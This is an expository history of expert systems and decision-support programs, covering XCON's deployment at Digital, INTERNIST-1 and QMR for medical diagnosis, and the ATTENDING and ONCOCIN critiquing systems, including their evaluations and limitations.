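In October and November 1979, Digital tested whether R1 was good enough to replace human experts. Six experts checked its configurations of the 50 most recent orders. They spent eight hours on the first, two on the second and about an hour on each of the others, and found 12 mistakes. Ten were in details finer than human configurers normally worked out. Digital and McDermott corrected the faults after every ten orders, so the program improved during the test. The experts thought R1 would probably do better than people, whose attention lapses, but McDermott gives no human scores for comparison.

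From May to December 1980, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders, although people at Digital had expected R1 to get at least 90% right before long. The causes fell fairly evenly into five groups: wrong component descriptions, wrong rules, missing rules, errors in the data entered, and reports that were themselves mistaken. The first three were faults in R1's own knowledge, so if each group accounted for a fifth of the reports, those faults affected about 24% of orders. The 12 mistakes in the test could also have affected up to 24% of its 50 orders. On this rough calculation, R1 did no worse in the factories than in the test, and the expectation of 90% had been too optimistic.

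Later figures are much better. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a teaching page, reports that XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95–98% accuracy. Bobrow and colleagues report that it was configuring over 97% of orders for VAX-11 systems. Both Middlesex University and Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* give the usual estimate of the savings, $25 million a year. Bobrow and colleagues explain the savings by noting that customers paid only once their machines were working, so every missing part delayed a payment. XCON also configured orders more consistently than the technical editors had, which allowed Digital to fine-tune its factories.

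The program needed constant work to reach this level. McDermott gives the rule counts up to the end of 1980. The later figures come from Polit, from Bobrow and colleagues, and from Soloway, Bachant and Jensen's *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (1987).

| Date | Rules | Stage of development |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | Prototype for simple orders |
| September 1979 | 750 | Version for the formal test |
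| June 1980 | 500 | Rewrite in a newer rule language |
| December 1980 | 850 | Corrections and new abilities |
| About 1984 | 2,500 | All VAX-11 systems made in the United States |
| 1986 | 3,500 | PDP-11 systems included |
| 1987 | 6,200 | About half the rules changing every year |

The jump between the last two rows is large enough to suggest that the writers counted differently or that one figure was out of date. At the 1987 rate, Digital's staff were changing some 3,100 rules a year, or about 60 a week. Some of the growth came from new demands on the system rather than from correcting mistakes. Bobrow and colleagues classify some 2,500 rules that Digital had added by 1986: about half refined the existing knowledge, 35% dealt with new types of computer and 15% extended the task, for example to floor layout.

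Digital planned a team of 12 to maintain the program in its first year. According to Polit, the group needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon to take over maintenance, because most members had no expertise in artificial intelligence and none knew the programming language. Digital later set up a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit considers maintenance probably the largest cost of an expert system.

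XCON came close to cancellation three times despite saving money on this scale. Bobrow and colleagues blame the word "expert", which led people at Digital to expect expert performance from a prototype that was still making beginner's mistakes.

### Decisions that belonged to the customer

In July 1980 a factory manager complained that R1 was less useful than it could be because it added missing parts to incomplete orders. This surprised McDermott, because adding those parts was one of the main reasons for building R1. But about 20% of orders arrived incomplete, and the factory would normally assemble what it could and contact the customer. Some customers had forgotten a part, while others wanted the leftover components as spares. The factory could not use R1's diagrams to build what the customer had ordered, because they always included the added parts. McDermott and two Digital engineers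 changed the program to configure incomplete orders twice, the second time leaving out any component that lacked a necessary part.

Rules could determine that a part was missing, but not whether the customer wanted it. Room layout raised a similar problem. The factory had no information about where the machine would go, so R1 at first assumed an endlessly long room and placed the equipment in a straight line. It therefore could not work out some cable lengths. A later version let the user describe the room and say where particular pieces should stand, then searched for a layout that met those wishes.

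Digital assigned much of this work to a companion program, XSEL, whose name came from "seller's assistant". XSEL helped a sales representative choose components to fit a customer's needs, then passed the order and any special constraints to XCON. Roughly, XSEL dealt with what the customer wanted, which only people could supply, and XCON worked out how to make the chosen parts work together. Digital also had people check XCON's output. In 1980 the technical editor for each factory's VAX-11/780 systems became R1's "supervisor" and passed only correct diagrams to the technicians.

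### Six limitations and their causes

XCON was among the most successful expert systems, yet its history illustrates most of the faults that critics found in such systems. In *What is a deep expert system?*, Keravnou and Washbrook (1989) accept that what they call first-generation systems often reached correct recommendations, but think that the systems' other faults had seriously reduced their acceptance in fields such as medicine.

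Getting knowledge out of experts takes a long time because they cannot simply list what they know. Digital's experts could describe the stages of configuration and correct a faulty diagram, but many details occurred to them only when they saw R1 make a mistake. In spring 1979, McDermott guessed that the prototype had about half the rules it needed, but it had tripled in size by September. For two subtasks, he wrote fixed procedures instead of rules because the experts swore that they had stated everything relevant, but they were wrong. A program that learned from thousands of finished configurations could avoid many of these interviews and still return a single answer. The difficulty therefore comes from writing knowledge by hand, and an advisory system with a hand-written knowledge base would have the same problem.

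A related cause of brittleness is that a rule applies whenever its conditions match, and a classic expert system has no general knowledge to fall back on when a case is unlike the ones its builders had in mind. The R1 prototype configured simple orders correctly, but special situations required twice as many rules as the basic task. The prototype also lacked the common sense to consider, as a person might, whether a customer had left a part out of an order on purpose. MYCIN had no model of how diseases cause symptoms, so it could not reason about an illness that its rules did not cover.

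Keravnou and Washbrook are particularly concerned about systems that fail to detect when a case lies outside their field. They imagine a program that manages breast cancer treatment for a patient who then also develops lung cancer. Unless the program detects the second disease, it may continue with a plan that no longer suits the patient. Adding rules would let the program handle more cases, but some would still fall outside its field. Another technology might fail more gradually, but any program that answers every case will sometimes answer one it cannot handle. Leaving the decision to a person helps only if that person knows enough to spot the error.

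Adding a rule can also change the effect of the old ones. Keravnou and Washbrook explain that rules interact through the conditions and conclusions they share, although the program contains no explicit description of how they fit together. For example, adding a special power-supply rule for unibus adaptors changes when the general rule applies, even if no one edits the general rule. In 1981, McDermott reported that major additions had required almost no changes to existing rules. By 1987, according to Soloway and colleagues, XCON still performed satisfactorily but was becoming harder and harder to change, and Digital was writing its successor in a new rule language, RIME, to make maintenance easier. This limitation does concern rules as a technology, or at least large, loosely organised collections of them, since XCON's maintainers would have had the same trouble if the program had only made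 suggestions to a technical editor.

Another complaint is that first-generation systems applied one fixed reasoning method to every case, usually one suited to routine cases. MYCIN's backward chaining, for instance, made doctors wait for the right question before they could supply a crucial fact. R1 is a partial counterexample because it switched to trial and error for packing circuit boards, though McDermott had to build in the switch beforehand. Rule-based programs and programs that return one answer can both contain several methods, so the rigidity came from how people designed these systems. Keravnou and Washbrook wanted later systems to plan a strategy for each case and revise it as new facts arrived.

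A rule-based system can usually explain a conclusion only by displaying the rules it applied, and the justification for those rules is often missing. A rule might forbid a 9-slot backplane in the second and third positions without any mention of voltage regulators, and R1's names for its subtasks were bare symbols with no description attached. CASNET, a medical program of the 1970s, could summarise the arguments for and against its final conclusion but could not show how it had reached it. Builders who wanted only a correct answer had little need to include such reasons. The omission hardly matters to a technician whose diagram works, but it is a more serious fault in an advisory system, whose user has to decide whether to follow a recommendation.

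Finally, these systems did not learn from experience. If R1 configured an order wrongly, it would repeat the mistake on identical orders until someone reported the problem, an engineer traced the cause and a programmer changed a rule. Keravnou and Washbrook mention case-based reasoning, in which a program reuses its past cases, as a promising line of research. Such a program could still return one answer, so this limitation also comes from hand-written rules. However, learning requires feedback. Configuration provides plenty, because a machine without an essential cable won't run. A firm that enters a new market sees how that market turned out but never sees the results of the alternatives, so even a program that could learn would have less to learn from.

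### What became of commercial expert systems

*Early Expert-Systems* (Gill, 1995) offers evidence against the first part of the usual account, in which technical limits like these drove builders away from expert systems and toward advisory systems. Gill located an important subset of the systems in a 1987 catalogue of commercial applications by telephone and collected detailed information about each. Most fell into disuse or were abandoned between 1987 and 1992, while about a third continued to thrive. Investors were also disappointed, because the market was an order of magnitude smaller than the $4 billion that forecasters had predicted.

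Gill found that managerial problems, rather than a failure to meet technical or economic goals, seemed to be the main reasons many systems were short-lived. Users did not accept the systems, companies could not keep the developers, the change from development to maintenance went badly, or the organisation's priorities shifted. *Exploring the factors associated with expert systems success* (Yoon, Guimaraes and O'Neal, 1995) likewise recommends that companies shape users' expectations, choose their experts more carefully and understand how a system will affect people's jobs. It also recommends technical measures, such as matching the development technique to the business problem.

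XCON's history fits Gill's account fairly well. The program had most of the classic limitations but survived because Digital kept paying people to correct and extend it. A smaller firm could have lost a similar program when the only person who understood its rules resigned, even if the program's answers were still good.

Managerial and technical causes can overlap, though. Users may reject a system because its explanations are poor, and maintenance may go badly because its rules interact in ways that nobody can follow. In such cases a technical weakness would lead to a managerial failure, even in a system that had met its original performance target. The catalogue may also have left out the worst technical failures, since a system that never worked was unlikely to appear in a list of commercial applications. Judging how unusual these losses were would require a similar survey of ordinary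 business software from the same years.

Gill's findings are therefore evidence against the claim that companies abandoned commercial expert systems mainly because the systems gave bad answers, but technical limits could still have been an indirect cause. The findings also don't show that companies replaced the abandoned systems with advisory ones. Switching to advisory systems would have solved only some of the problems Gill lists. Users might have accepted a program more readily if it left the decision to them, but the company would still have had to keep its developers and maintain the knowledge base.

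Pride is better evidence for the usual story. Xerox began developing the program in 1984 to help engineers design the paper path inside copiers. Bobrow and colleagues, one of whom had worked on it, describe Pride as a designer's assistant because it would always lack some of the knowledge and criteria for a design. Pride could generate designs, check them against constraints and suggest changes, such as a wider roller. When its suggestions failed to produce an acceptable design, it prompted the engineer for guidance. In one test it found flaws in an engineer's design and proposed a new one that avoided them. Its builders also expected the engineer and the program to explore more designs together than either could alone. Incomplete knowledge was thus one reason Xerox gave Pride a support role, but Xerox chose that role at the start, not to rescue a failed expert system.

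## INTERNIST-1 and QMR: from a single diagnosis to a tool the doctor directs

Xerox gave Pride a support role from the beginning, but a group at the University of Pittsburgh started with a program that worked through a case and gave a diagnosis. The program, INTERNIST-1, covered all of internal medicine. In the 1980s the group moved to a support role by putting the same medical knowledge into Quick Medical Reference (QMR), a set of tools that doctors could use as they liked.

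Jack Myers, a renowned diagnostician and former chair of Pittsburgh's department of medicine, started the project in the early 1970s with Harry Pople, a computer scientist who had worked with Herbert Simon as a doctoral student. Myers gives two motives in *The background of INTERNIST I and QMR*. Internal medicine had outgrown what any one person could know, and busy doctors often failed to think of the right diagnosis, particularly an unusual one, even when they knew the relevant facts. A computer could help with the second problem just by mentioning the disease, without deciding whether the patient had it.

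Pople's first version reasoned from anatomy and the mechanisms of disease. It was slow and often got stuck in loops, so the group dropped it after about a year and adopted a simpler method based on lists of findings.

### Profiles and points

The knowledge base of INTERNIST-1 consists mainly of disease profiles. Each profile lists the findings that doctors have reported in patients with the disease, including symptoms, physical signs, laboratory results and facts such as age. *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) describes a knowledge base of over 500 diseases and about 3,550 findings that took 15 person-years to build.

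Three numbers determine how a finding affects the score of a disease. The evoking strength expresses how strongly the finding suggests the disease, and the frequency expresses how often patients with the disease have the finding. The import expresses how badly the finding needs an explanation, whatever the disease. The program converts these numbers into points on scales that rise steeply:

| Stored number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
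|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evoking strength: points gained when the patient has the finding | 1 | 4 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| Frequency: points lost when the patient lacks the finding | – | 1 | 4 | 7 | 15 | 30 |
| Import: points lost when the disease does not explain a finding | – | 2 | 6 | 10 | 20 | 40 |

This example uses an invented patient and numbers from the published profile of alcoholic hepatitis, a liver inflammation caused by drinking. It leaves out age and sex. The doctor enters five findings that are present and one that is absent.

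| Entry | Stored number | Points |
|---|---|---|
| History of chronic alcoholism | Evoking strength 2 | +10 |
| Spider-shaped blood vessels on the skin | Evoking strength 2 | +10 |
| Moderately raised liver enzyme (SGOT 120 to 400) | Evoking strength 2 | +10 |
| Jaundice | Evoking strength 1 | +4 |
| Loss of appetite | Evoking strength 0 | +1 |
| No fever | Frequency 4 | −15 |
| Total | | 20 |

The profile explains all five findings, so there is no import penalty. If the patient also had a massively enlarged spleen, which is not in the profile, the score would fall by 40, because Myers gave that finding the highest import.

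A score of 20 means little alone, because the program compares each disease with its competitors. It treats two diseases as competitors if together they explain no more of the patient's findings than one of them does alone. Otherwise, the patient may have both. This rule lets the program compare one liver disease with another while setting aside findings that may come from a separate problem, such as a heart condition.

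The program diagnoses the leading disease if that disease has no competitor or is at least 90 points ahead of the nearest one. The developers chose 90 because it slightly exceeds the 80 points a disease receives for a finding that occurs in no other disease.

Suppose another liver disease scores −10 for the invented patient, 30 points behind alcoholic hepatitis. The lead is too small, so the program asks questions that could separate the two. If a biopsy reveals both certain white blood cells around the liver's portal areas and clumps of protein called Mallory bodies, alcoholic hepatitis gains 20 points for each and reaches 60. If the other disease explains neither finding and each has an import of 4, it loses 40 points and falls to −50. The lead is now 110, and the program concludes alcoholic hepatitis. If the biopsy reveals neither, alcoholic hepatitis loses 30 points for the missing cells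 and 7 for the missing Mallory bodies, which drops it to −17, behind the other disease.

### How the program ran a session

The point scores also determined what the program asked. When two to four diseases, including the leader, were within 45 points of the top score, it chose questions that would widen the gaps between their scores. When there were five or more, it asked about findings common in those diseases, so that negative answers would eliminate some of them. When the runner-up was 46 to 89 points behind, it looked for strong evidence for the leader. It asked about the patient's history and physical signs before requesting expensive or dangerous tests.

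Miller and his co-developers reproduce a session about a woman over 55 with jaundice, abdominal swelling and many other complaints. The user first entered 50 findings that were present and 15 that were absent, using the program's own vocabulary. The program narrowed the liver problem to two diseases, chronic active hepatitis and primary biliary cirrhosis. It then prompted the user for information about cholesterol, fatty deposits in the skin, abnormal red blood cells, kidney function and a urine test. After every answer came back "no" or "not available", it concluded that the liver disease was chronic active hepatitis.

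After each diagnosis, the program set aside every finding that the disease could explain and started again with the rest. It also gave bonus points to diseases linked to the one it had just diagnosed. In this case, the links led it to consider and then diagnose fluid in the abdomen and a brain disturbance caused by the failing liver. If it ran out of useful questions before one diagnosis was clearly ahead, it listed the competing diagnoses in order without choosing one. It could never withdraw a diagnosis, even when later answers contradicted it.

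### Nineteen hospital cases

For the first systematic test, the developers used *Case Records of the Massachusetts General Hospital*, a series in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In each case, an invited discussant tries to diagnose a real patient before a pathologist gives the answer. INTERNIST-1 received only the findings available to the discussant. The developers took 19 cases from 1969, a year they had not used while building the program, and compared its diagnoses with those of the discussants and the hospital's clinicians. The patients had 43 major diagnoses in total.

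| | INTERNIST-1 | Hospital clinicians | Case discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, stated as definite | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct, first on an unresolved list | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Wrong diagnoses stated as definite | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| Wrong diagnoses first on an unresolved list | 6 | 5 | 2 |

The program found 25 of the 43 diagnoses, or 58%, compared with 65% for the clinicians and 81% for the discussants. The program and the clinicians differed by only three diagnoses, too few to rank them with confidence. The discussants were clearly better, though they also made more definite mistakes than the program. In seven instances INTERNIST-1 made a correct diagnosis that the clinicians or the discussant had missed, so even a less accurate program could have been useful to them.

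The choice of cases favoured the program. The developers reviewed 42 cases and excluded 23 because at least one major diagnosis was missing from the knowledge base. They reasoned that these cases would not be a fair test, because the program could not name a disease it had no profile for. In *Diagnostic Support*, a commentary on the evaluation, Van Ginneken (1999) objects that a test must also be fair to the user. A doctor who doesn't see a disease on the list cannot easily tell whether the program rejected it or had no profile of it. More than half of the cases reviewed would have put a doctor in that position. The program also benefited from the skill of the doctors who had already examined the patients and recorded their findings.

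The most frequent error, which occurred six times, was attributing a finding to the wrong cause. In one case the program concluded that the patient had a brain disturbance due to liver disease and attributed the patient's low blood potassium to it. Low potassium can help bring on the disturbance, so the program should have looked for a separate cause of the low potassium, but the profile listed causes and effects together without distinguishing them. In another case the program could not tell whether the pancreas or the liver was pressing on the stomach, and diagnosed liver cancer when the patient had pancreatitis.

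Related findings also counted twice. Bilirubin in the blood usually comes with bilirubin in the urine, yet the program added points for each. MYCIN had a similar fault in the way its weak rules accumulated. The program also could not represent the order of events. Miller later compared appendicitis, in which pain starts around the navel and moves to the lower right abdomen within hours, with Crohn's disease, in which pain in the lower right abdomen may last a long time before pain appears around the navel. The entries for a patient with appendicitis and one with Crohn's disease could be identical except for the words "acute" and "chronic".

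Miller and colleagues concluded that INTERNIST-1 was not reliable enough for clinical use. The developers then split over what to do. Pople and others set out to build a better consultant, CADUCEUS, which would reason about causes, time and severity. This required much richer disease profiles, but the medical literature seldom described the course of an illness in enough detail to fill them in. Myers remarked that he had already spent ten years on the knowledge base and did not have another hundred. He and Miller kept the profiles as they were and looked for a different way to use them.

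### The "Greek Oracle"

In *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, Miller and Masarie (1990) argue that the early developers had chosen too ambitious a model of how a computer should help with diagnosis, and that this contributed to doctors' reluctance to accept such systems. Fred Masarie, a doctor, had joined Miller in writing QMR. The two were criticising their own earlier work, and describe how their experience with INTERNIST-1 changed their views.

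Under the Greek Oracle model, a doctor brings a case to the program, answers its questions and waits for its verdict. Shortliffe, one of MYCIN's creators, agreed with the criticism in *Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine* (1991). He wrote that such programs made poor use of doctors' special skill in observing patients and gave doctors too little control over the session, so they could not choose how to apply the program's knowledge to a particular case.

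Doctors were already free to ignore INTERNIST-1's diagnosis, so the criticism was mainly that they could not direct its inquiry. A doctor could not tell the program to concentrate on a suspected disease, and once it had reached a diagnosis, the findings that diagnosis explained no longer counted towards any other disease. A doctor who thought the first conclusion was wrong could do little within the session except reject the outcome.

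The oracle also had practical drawbacks. *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (Miller, 2010) reports that a session took 60 to 90 minutes, including the time needed to translate the case into the program's vocabulary. Only people with an account on a research computer at Stanford could run one directly. The developers also realised that few doctors lose all their diagnostic ability when they meet a difficult case. Most need help with a particular step, but INTERNIST-1 made them go through every step.

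### What the doctor could do with QMR

QMR began as a way for Myers to browse the knowledge base on a personal computer instead of in the several-hundred-page printout that Miller made for him every month. Miller added diagnostic functions as the machines became more powerful. The finished program worked at three levels: an electronic textbook, a set of tools for combining a few facts, and a full consultant like INTERNIST-1. The doctor chose the function, and most requests took a few seconds to a few minutes.

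| What the doctor wanted | What QMR displayed |
|---|---|
| To look up a disease, such as acute intermittent porphyria | Its most common findings |
| To avoid confusing one disease with another, such as gout | Diseases with very similar findings |
| To explain a few worrying findings | A ranked list of diseases and combinations of related diseases |
| To check a suspected diagnosis against a case | Findings it explains, expected findings that are absent, and findings to check next |
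| To screen a patient with a known disease, such as diabetes | Signs of possible complications, such as protein in the urine |

QMR's third function listed possible diagnoses and left the doctor to narrow them down, whereas INTERNIST-1 would have continued asking questions to reduce the list. In Miller's example, a patient had fever, a heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low proportion of red cells in the blood. QMR listed 135 possibilities. The first was subacute bacterial endocarditis, an infection of the heart's lining, which could account for all four findings. Leukaemia and a combination of rheumatoid arthritis with two complications were further down. The doctor could look through the list, discard what didn't fit the patient and use another function to examine what was left.

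In the fourth function, the doctor proposed the diagnosis and the program commented on it, which reversed the order of an INTERNIST-1 session. Designers of critiquing systems built whole programs around this idea. Van Ginneken also credits QMR with better explanations and an option to keep considering a finding after one disease had explained it. Data entry became easier too. INTERNIST-1 accepted only the exact phrase for pain in the upper right abdomen, while QMR recognised "PAI ABD RUQ".

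Both programs could use the same profiles because the profiles described diseases and contained no instructions for running a consultation. MYCIN's rules mixed medical facts with decisions about what to do next, which made it difficult for William Clancey to use them for teaching. Myers had kept the profiles separate from the diagnostic method and refused to adjust them to improve the program's results on test cases. He included a finding only if two separate groups had reported it from their own patients. Contributors typically spent two to four weeks on a disease and read 50 to 250 articles.

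These descriptions also stayed current longer than many expert systems' rules. Miller estimates that the known findings of a typical disease change by 1% to 3% a year, whereas Digital was changing about half of XCON's rules each year. He notes that the best treatments change much faster than the signs of an untreated illness, which helps explain why MYCIN's advice on antibiotics went out of date so quickly. Even so, QMR's knowledge base had taken about 50 person-years of work by 2010.

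### A test on 105 cases

Berner, Webster and colleagues tested QMR and three other commercial programs, Dxplain, Iliad and Meditel, in *Performance of four computer based diagnostic systems* (1994). Ten expert clinicians wrote summaries of 105 difficult cases based on real patients. The researchers entered each case in each program's vocabulary and compared the resulting lists of diagnoses with the experts' list.

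Depending on the program, the correct diagnosis appeared in 52% to 71% of cases. On average, 19% to 37% of the diagnoses on a program's list were relevant, or about four to seven on a list of 20. The programs also omitted, on average, more than half of the diagnoses that the experts had considered reasonable. No program was best on every measure. For QMR alone, *The Effectiveness of Electronic Differential Diagnoses (DDX) Generators*, a later meta-analysis, gives a pooled rate of 64% for retrieving the correct diagnosis, though the results varied widely between studies.

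Relying on a program with this record for the diagnosis would be dangerous, since it would often leave the doctor without the right answer. But each program also suggested an average of about two diagnoses per case that the experts had not thought of but judged relevant when they saw them. Myers had wanted to give busy practitioners this kind of help. Less specialised doctors might gain more from such a list than the experts did, provided they could recognise the useful suggestions.

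Berner and colleagues recommend the programs for physicians who can pick out the relevant information and ignore the rest. But a doctor who needs help with a diagnosis may be the least able to do this, and irrelevant suggestions could lead to needless tests. The experiment measured the quality of the lists but did not establish whether doctors who read them made better diagnoses.

QMR did not win over the medical profession either. Masarie left the university in 1990 to form a company to market it, and a subsidiary of the Hearst Corporation soon bought the business. Sales eventually faltered. Miller suspects that buyers received too little training, because he had seen capable doctors fail to use the program productively after a one-hour lecture. They needed to work on problems of their own with an experienced user beside them. Van Ginneken puts more weight on the lack of a connection to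 patients' records, so doctors had to enter the data again. She adds that doctors who feel sure of a diagnosis won't consult a program, even if they are wrong. These obstacles suggest that the oracle model was at most one reason doctors had ignored diagnostic programs, since many also ignored its replacement.

### Why a question with an answer led to advice

Diagnosis seems to suit an expert system, as Beemer and Gregg define the term. The woman with jaundice either had chronic active hepatitis or did not, and a pathologist could usually settle such questions. Although the diseases remained just as definite, the developers moved from a program that gave an answer to one that offered advice.

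Part of their reasoning concerned the nature of diagnosis. Miller objects to treating it as a single act of matching a patient to a disease. The doctor has to draw out the patient's story, decide which complaints matter, choose tests as the illness develops, and sometimes try a treatment to see whether it works. In Gorry and Morton's terms, the choice among diagnoses may have a correct answer, but there is no complete procedure for finding the facts. There may be no single correct moment to stop looking, either. A liver biopsy might settle the diagnosis, but it carries a risk, and a patient could reasonably refuse it.

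The program's errors also contributed to the change, but they don't fully explain it. Pople saw the same 1982 results as Miller and Myers and responded by trying to build a better consultant. Miller and Myers gave up that aim largely because collecting the necessary knowledge would have taken too long. With unlimited time and better medical records, they might have continued.

In his own account of QMR, Miller says its central idea was that an intelligent clinician was the most important part of computer-assisted diagnosis. The doctor could see the patient, knew the order in which the symptoms had appeared, and could notice things the program had no term for. This argument is strong against INTERNIST-1, which could record little of what a doctor knew. It would be weaker against a program that could take in the whole history, although someone would still have to get that history from the patient.

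QMR still offered the full consultation. A doctor could submit one case for a diagnosis, then use the same profiles to check their own suspicion about the next.

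## ATTENDING, ONCOCIN and JANUS: systems that criticise the user's own plan

A critiquing system always comments on a plan that the user proposes, as QMR did when it checked a doctor's suspected diagnosis. Spelling checkers are a simpler example, marking words the writer has chosen that may be wrong. *Introducing expert critiquing systems* (Hagglund, 1993) distinguishes such programs, which run a fixed algorithm, from expert critics, which need knowledge of a field such as medicine or circuit design.

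Unlike an expert system, a critiquing system receives the user's own solution along with a description of the problem, and comments on that solution. It may warn of a risk, point out an omission, suggest an alternative or approve the plan. In *Critiquing systems for decision support*, a report for Canada's defence research agency, Irandoust (2006) presents critiquing as a remedy for two weaknesses of expert systems, which need a clearly specified problem and leave users to accept or reject a solution they did not help produce and may not understand.

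Critics can examine a plan in two ways. A differential critic works out its own solution and comments on how the user's plan differs from it. An analytical critic checks parts of the user's plan directly and may have no complete solution of its own. Suppose the shop manager in the stock example proposes ordering 400 parts at a time. A differential critic would calculate the cheapest order, 300, and report that the manager's order costs $50 more a year. An analytical critic might lack the formula but still warn that the storeroom holds only 350. The choice of a new market depends on the owners' aims, so a differential critic would have no reliable solution to compare with their plan. An analytical critic could still point out that a $500,000 loss would exceed their reserves.

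Hagglund thinks a critic is usually harder to build than a conventional expert system for the same task, because it must both find a good solution and comment on many others that users might propose. But he also thinks critics can be useful with only partial knowledge. The two claims are compatible if the extra work falls mainly on differential critics, while an analytical critic can start with a few checks and acquire more. Hagglund suggests that a company could start using a limited critic and extend it until it can solve problems alone. Digital could not do this with XCON, which had to produce whole configurations while its rules still had many gaps.

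### An anaesthetic plan in ATTENDING

Perry Miller, an anaesthetist and computer scientist at Yale (not the Miller who developed QMR), built ATTENDING in the early 1980s to critique anaesthesia plans before an operation. In American hospitals, an attending physician supervises residents, the doctors still in training. Miller (1983) reports in *Medical Plan-Analysis* that the program was being used experimentally to teach anaesthesia residents.

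The anaesthetist enters the patient's medical problems, the operation and a proposed plan. In an invented example, a man with asthma breaks his ankle an hour after a large meal and needs surgery at once. The resident plans to put him to sleep with thiopental, insert a breathing tube immediately and keep him asleep with halothane gas. A critiquing system with the relevant knowledge could comment on each part of this plan.

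| Part of the plan | Concern for this patient | Alternative and its drawback |
|---|---|---|
| General anaesthetic | His stomach is full, and vomit could enter his lungs while he is unconscious | A spinal anaesthetic keeps him awake but can lower his blood pressure |
| Thiopental | It does not relax the airways | Ketamine relaxes them but can raise blood pressure and cause hallucinations |
| Breathing tube | It can set off an asthma attack | A mask irritates the airways less but leaves the lungs unprotected |
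| Halothane | Little, because it relaxes the airways | None needed |

The patient's full stomach is a reason to use a breathing tube, but his asthma is a reason to avoid one, so the resident cannot avoid both risks under a general anaesthetic. A spinal anaesthetic reduces both, but the patient may refuse to be awake during the ankle surgery. Miller considers identifying and discussing such trade-offs central to the method.

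ATTENDING finds alternatives to the resident's plan in a network of decisions. The first decision might be between general and spinal anaesthesia. General anaesthesia then leads to further choices about how to put the patient to sleep, protect the airway and keep the patient asleep. The resident's plan is one path through this network, and the program can explore the others. It compares their risks and benefits using rules of thumb instead of calculating an exact probability and cost for every complication. This makes the comparison feasible, but somebody's judgment about which risks are worse is built into the program, as it was in MYCIN's certainty factors.

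Miller expected this approach to have social, medical and legal advantages over programs that simulate a doctor's decision and, in effect, tell doctors how to practise. Two competent anaesthetists may prefer different techniques, and a program that criticises their plans can accept either. A program that names a single best technique makes the other anaesthetist look wrong, which could matter in court if the patient is harmed. The argument fits the survey in which doctors objected to dogmatic advice. But it was a prediction about acceptance, and trials with residents could not settle it because residents are used to having their plans criticised.

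A critic of this kind has the drawback of commenting only after the user has settled on a plan. A resident who has spent ten minutes working out a general anaesthetic may try to repair that plan and give too little thought to a spinal anaesthetic. ATTENDING's network reduces the problem because the program can suggest a different technique as well as a different drug, but the resident may still not take the suggestion seriously. Commenting after the plan is useful in teaching, because residents have to think the case through before they see any advice. It would suit a doctor with no plan much less well, since that doctor needs a consultant to propose one.

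### ONCOCIN and the cancer protocols

The Stanford group that had built MYCIN first designed ONCOCIN as a consultation system for a clinic where doctors treated cancer patients in clinical trials. The best treatment for most cancers was unknown, so each trial assigned patients at random to one of two or more treatments and compared the results. A written protocol specified the drugs, their doses and the data to collect.

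Shortliffe, Scott and colleagues, in *An Expert System for Oncology Protocol Management*, describe protocols that often ran to 40 or 60 pages and could involve eight to ten drugs. A major cancer centre might use 30 to 60 protocols at once. The clinic tried to keep the documents at hand, but busy doctors often relied on memory. Some patients received too much or too little of a drug, and departures from the protocol also spoiled the trial's data.

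This is another decision with a procedure but no known correct answer, like the discount set by company policy. Nobody knew which treatment was best, but once a patient was assigned to one, the protocol largely determined the dose. The protocol could not cover every complication, so doctors still had to use their judgment.

After examining a patient, the doctor used a terminal to review earlier visits and enter the new findings. ONCOCIN then recommended drugs, doses, tests and a date for the next visit. Two of its rules show how it adjusted doses. Cancer drugs can reduce the number of white blood cells, which fight infection, and of platelets, which help blood to clot. When the counts are too low, RULE078 works out the reduction that each count calls for and uses the lower of the two doses. Suppose the previous dose was 40 milligrams per square metre of body surface, and the patient has a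 surface of 1.8 square metres. If the white cells call for 75% of the previous dose and the platelets for 50%, the new dose is

40 × 0.50 × 1.8 = 36 mg

RULE075 applies when the doctor had to abandon a patient's last cycle of treatment. For two drug combinations used against Hodgkin's disease, it sets the first dose of the next cycle at 75% of the previous one, even if the blood counts have recovered. The same patient would then receive 40 × 0.75 × 1.8 = 54 mg.

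The Stanford group corrected several of MYCIN's faults in ONCOCIN. The new system stored the results of every visit, so it could follow changes over months, whereas MYCIN assessed a patient at a single point in time. It could also reason forwards from whatever the doctor entered. Its knowledge was easier to collect because much of it was already in the protocols. Encoding Stanford's most complex protocol, for a type of lung cancer, took only a month, though the builders still needed oncologists to resolve questions the protocols left open.

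ONCOCIN had a support role from the start, because doctors could approve or change each recommendation, and the system recorded their changes for later review. But the program produced the first plan, and the doctor had to edit it.

### Turning the consultant into a critic

Regular use showed that this order annoyed some doctors. In 1983, Curtis Langlotz and Edward Shortliffe described a remedy in *Adapting a consultation system to critique user plans*. The doctor entered a treatment first, then ONCOCIN worked out its own in the background, compared the two, and explained any significant differences. Usually there were none, and it did not interrupt the doctor. This made ONCOCIN a differential critic. It is a good example of Hagglund's point that a critic may be preferable even where a program can produce the right answer, because users may accept it more readily.

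It is difficult to define which differences between ONCOCIN's plan and the doctor's are significant. If ONCOCIN calculates a dose of 36 mg, commenting on an entry of 35 mg would waste the doctor's time, but staying silent about 72 mg, the unreduced dose, could be dangerous. A threshold of, say, 10% would separate these cases, but many differences are not a matter of size. For example, a doctor might respond to low blood counts by postponing treatment for a week instead of halving the doses. A line-by-line comparison would report that every drug is missing from the doctor's plan, although the doctor has made only one decision, about timing. To comment sensibly, the program needs to recognise the delay as another response to the same problem.

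Mark Musen and colleagues reported in 1985 that ONCOCIN could not easily critique plans without added knowledge of how treatment protocols are structured. Its control blocks already made some structure explicit by listing the steps for tasks such as calculating a dose, but those steps were for producing ONCOCIN's own recommendation. A critiquing program also has to interpret a plan that someone else produced in a different way. Knowledge of how a protocol's cycles, drug combinations and individual doses fit together helps it do that.

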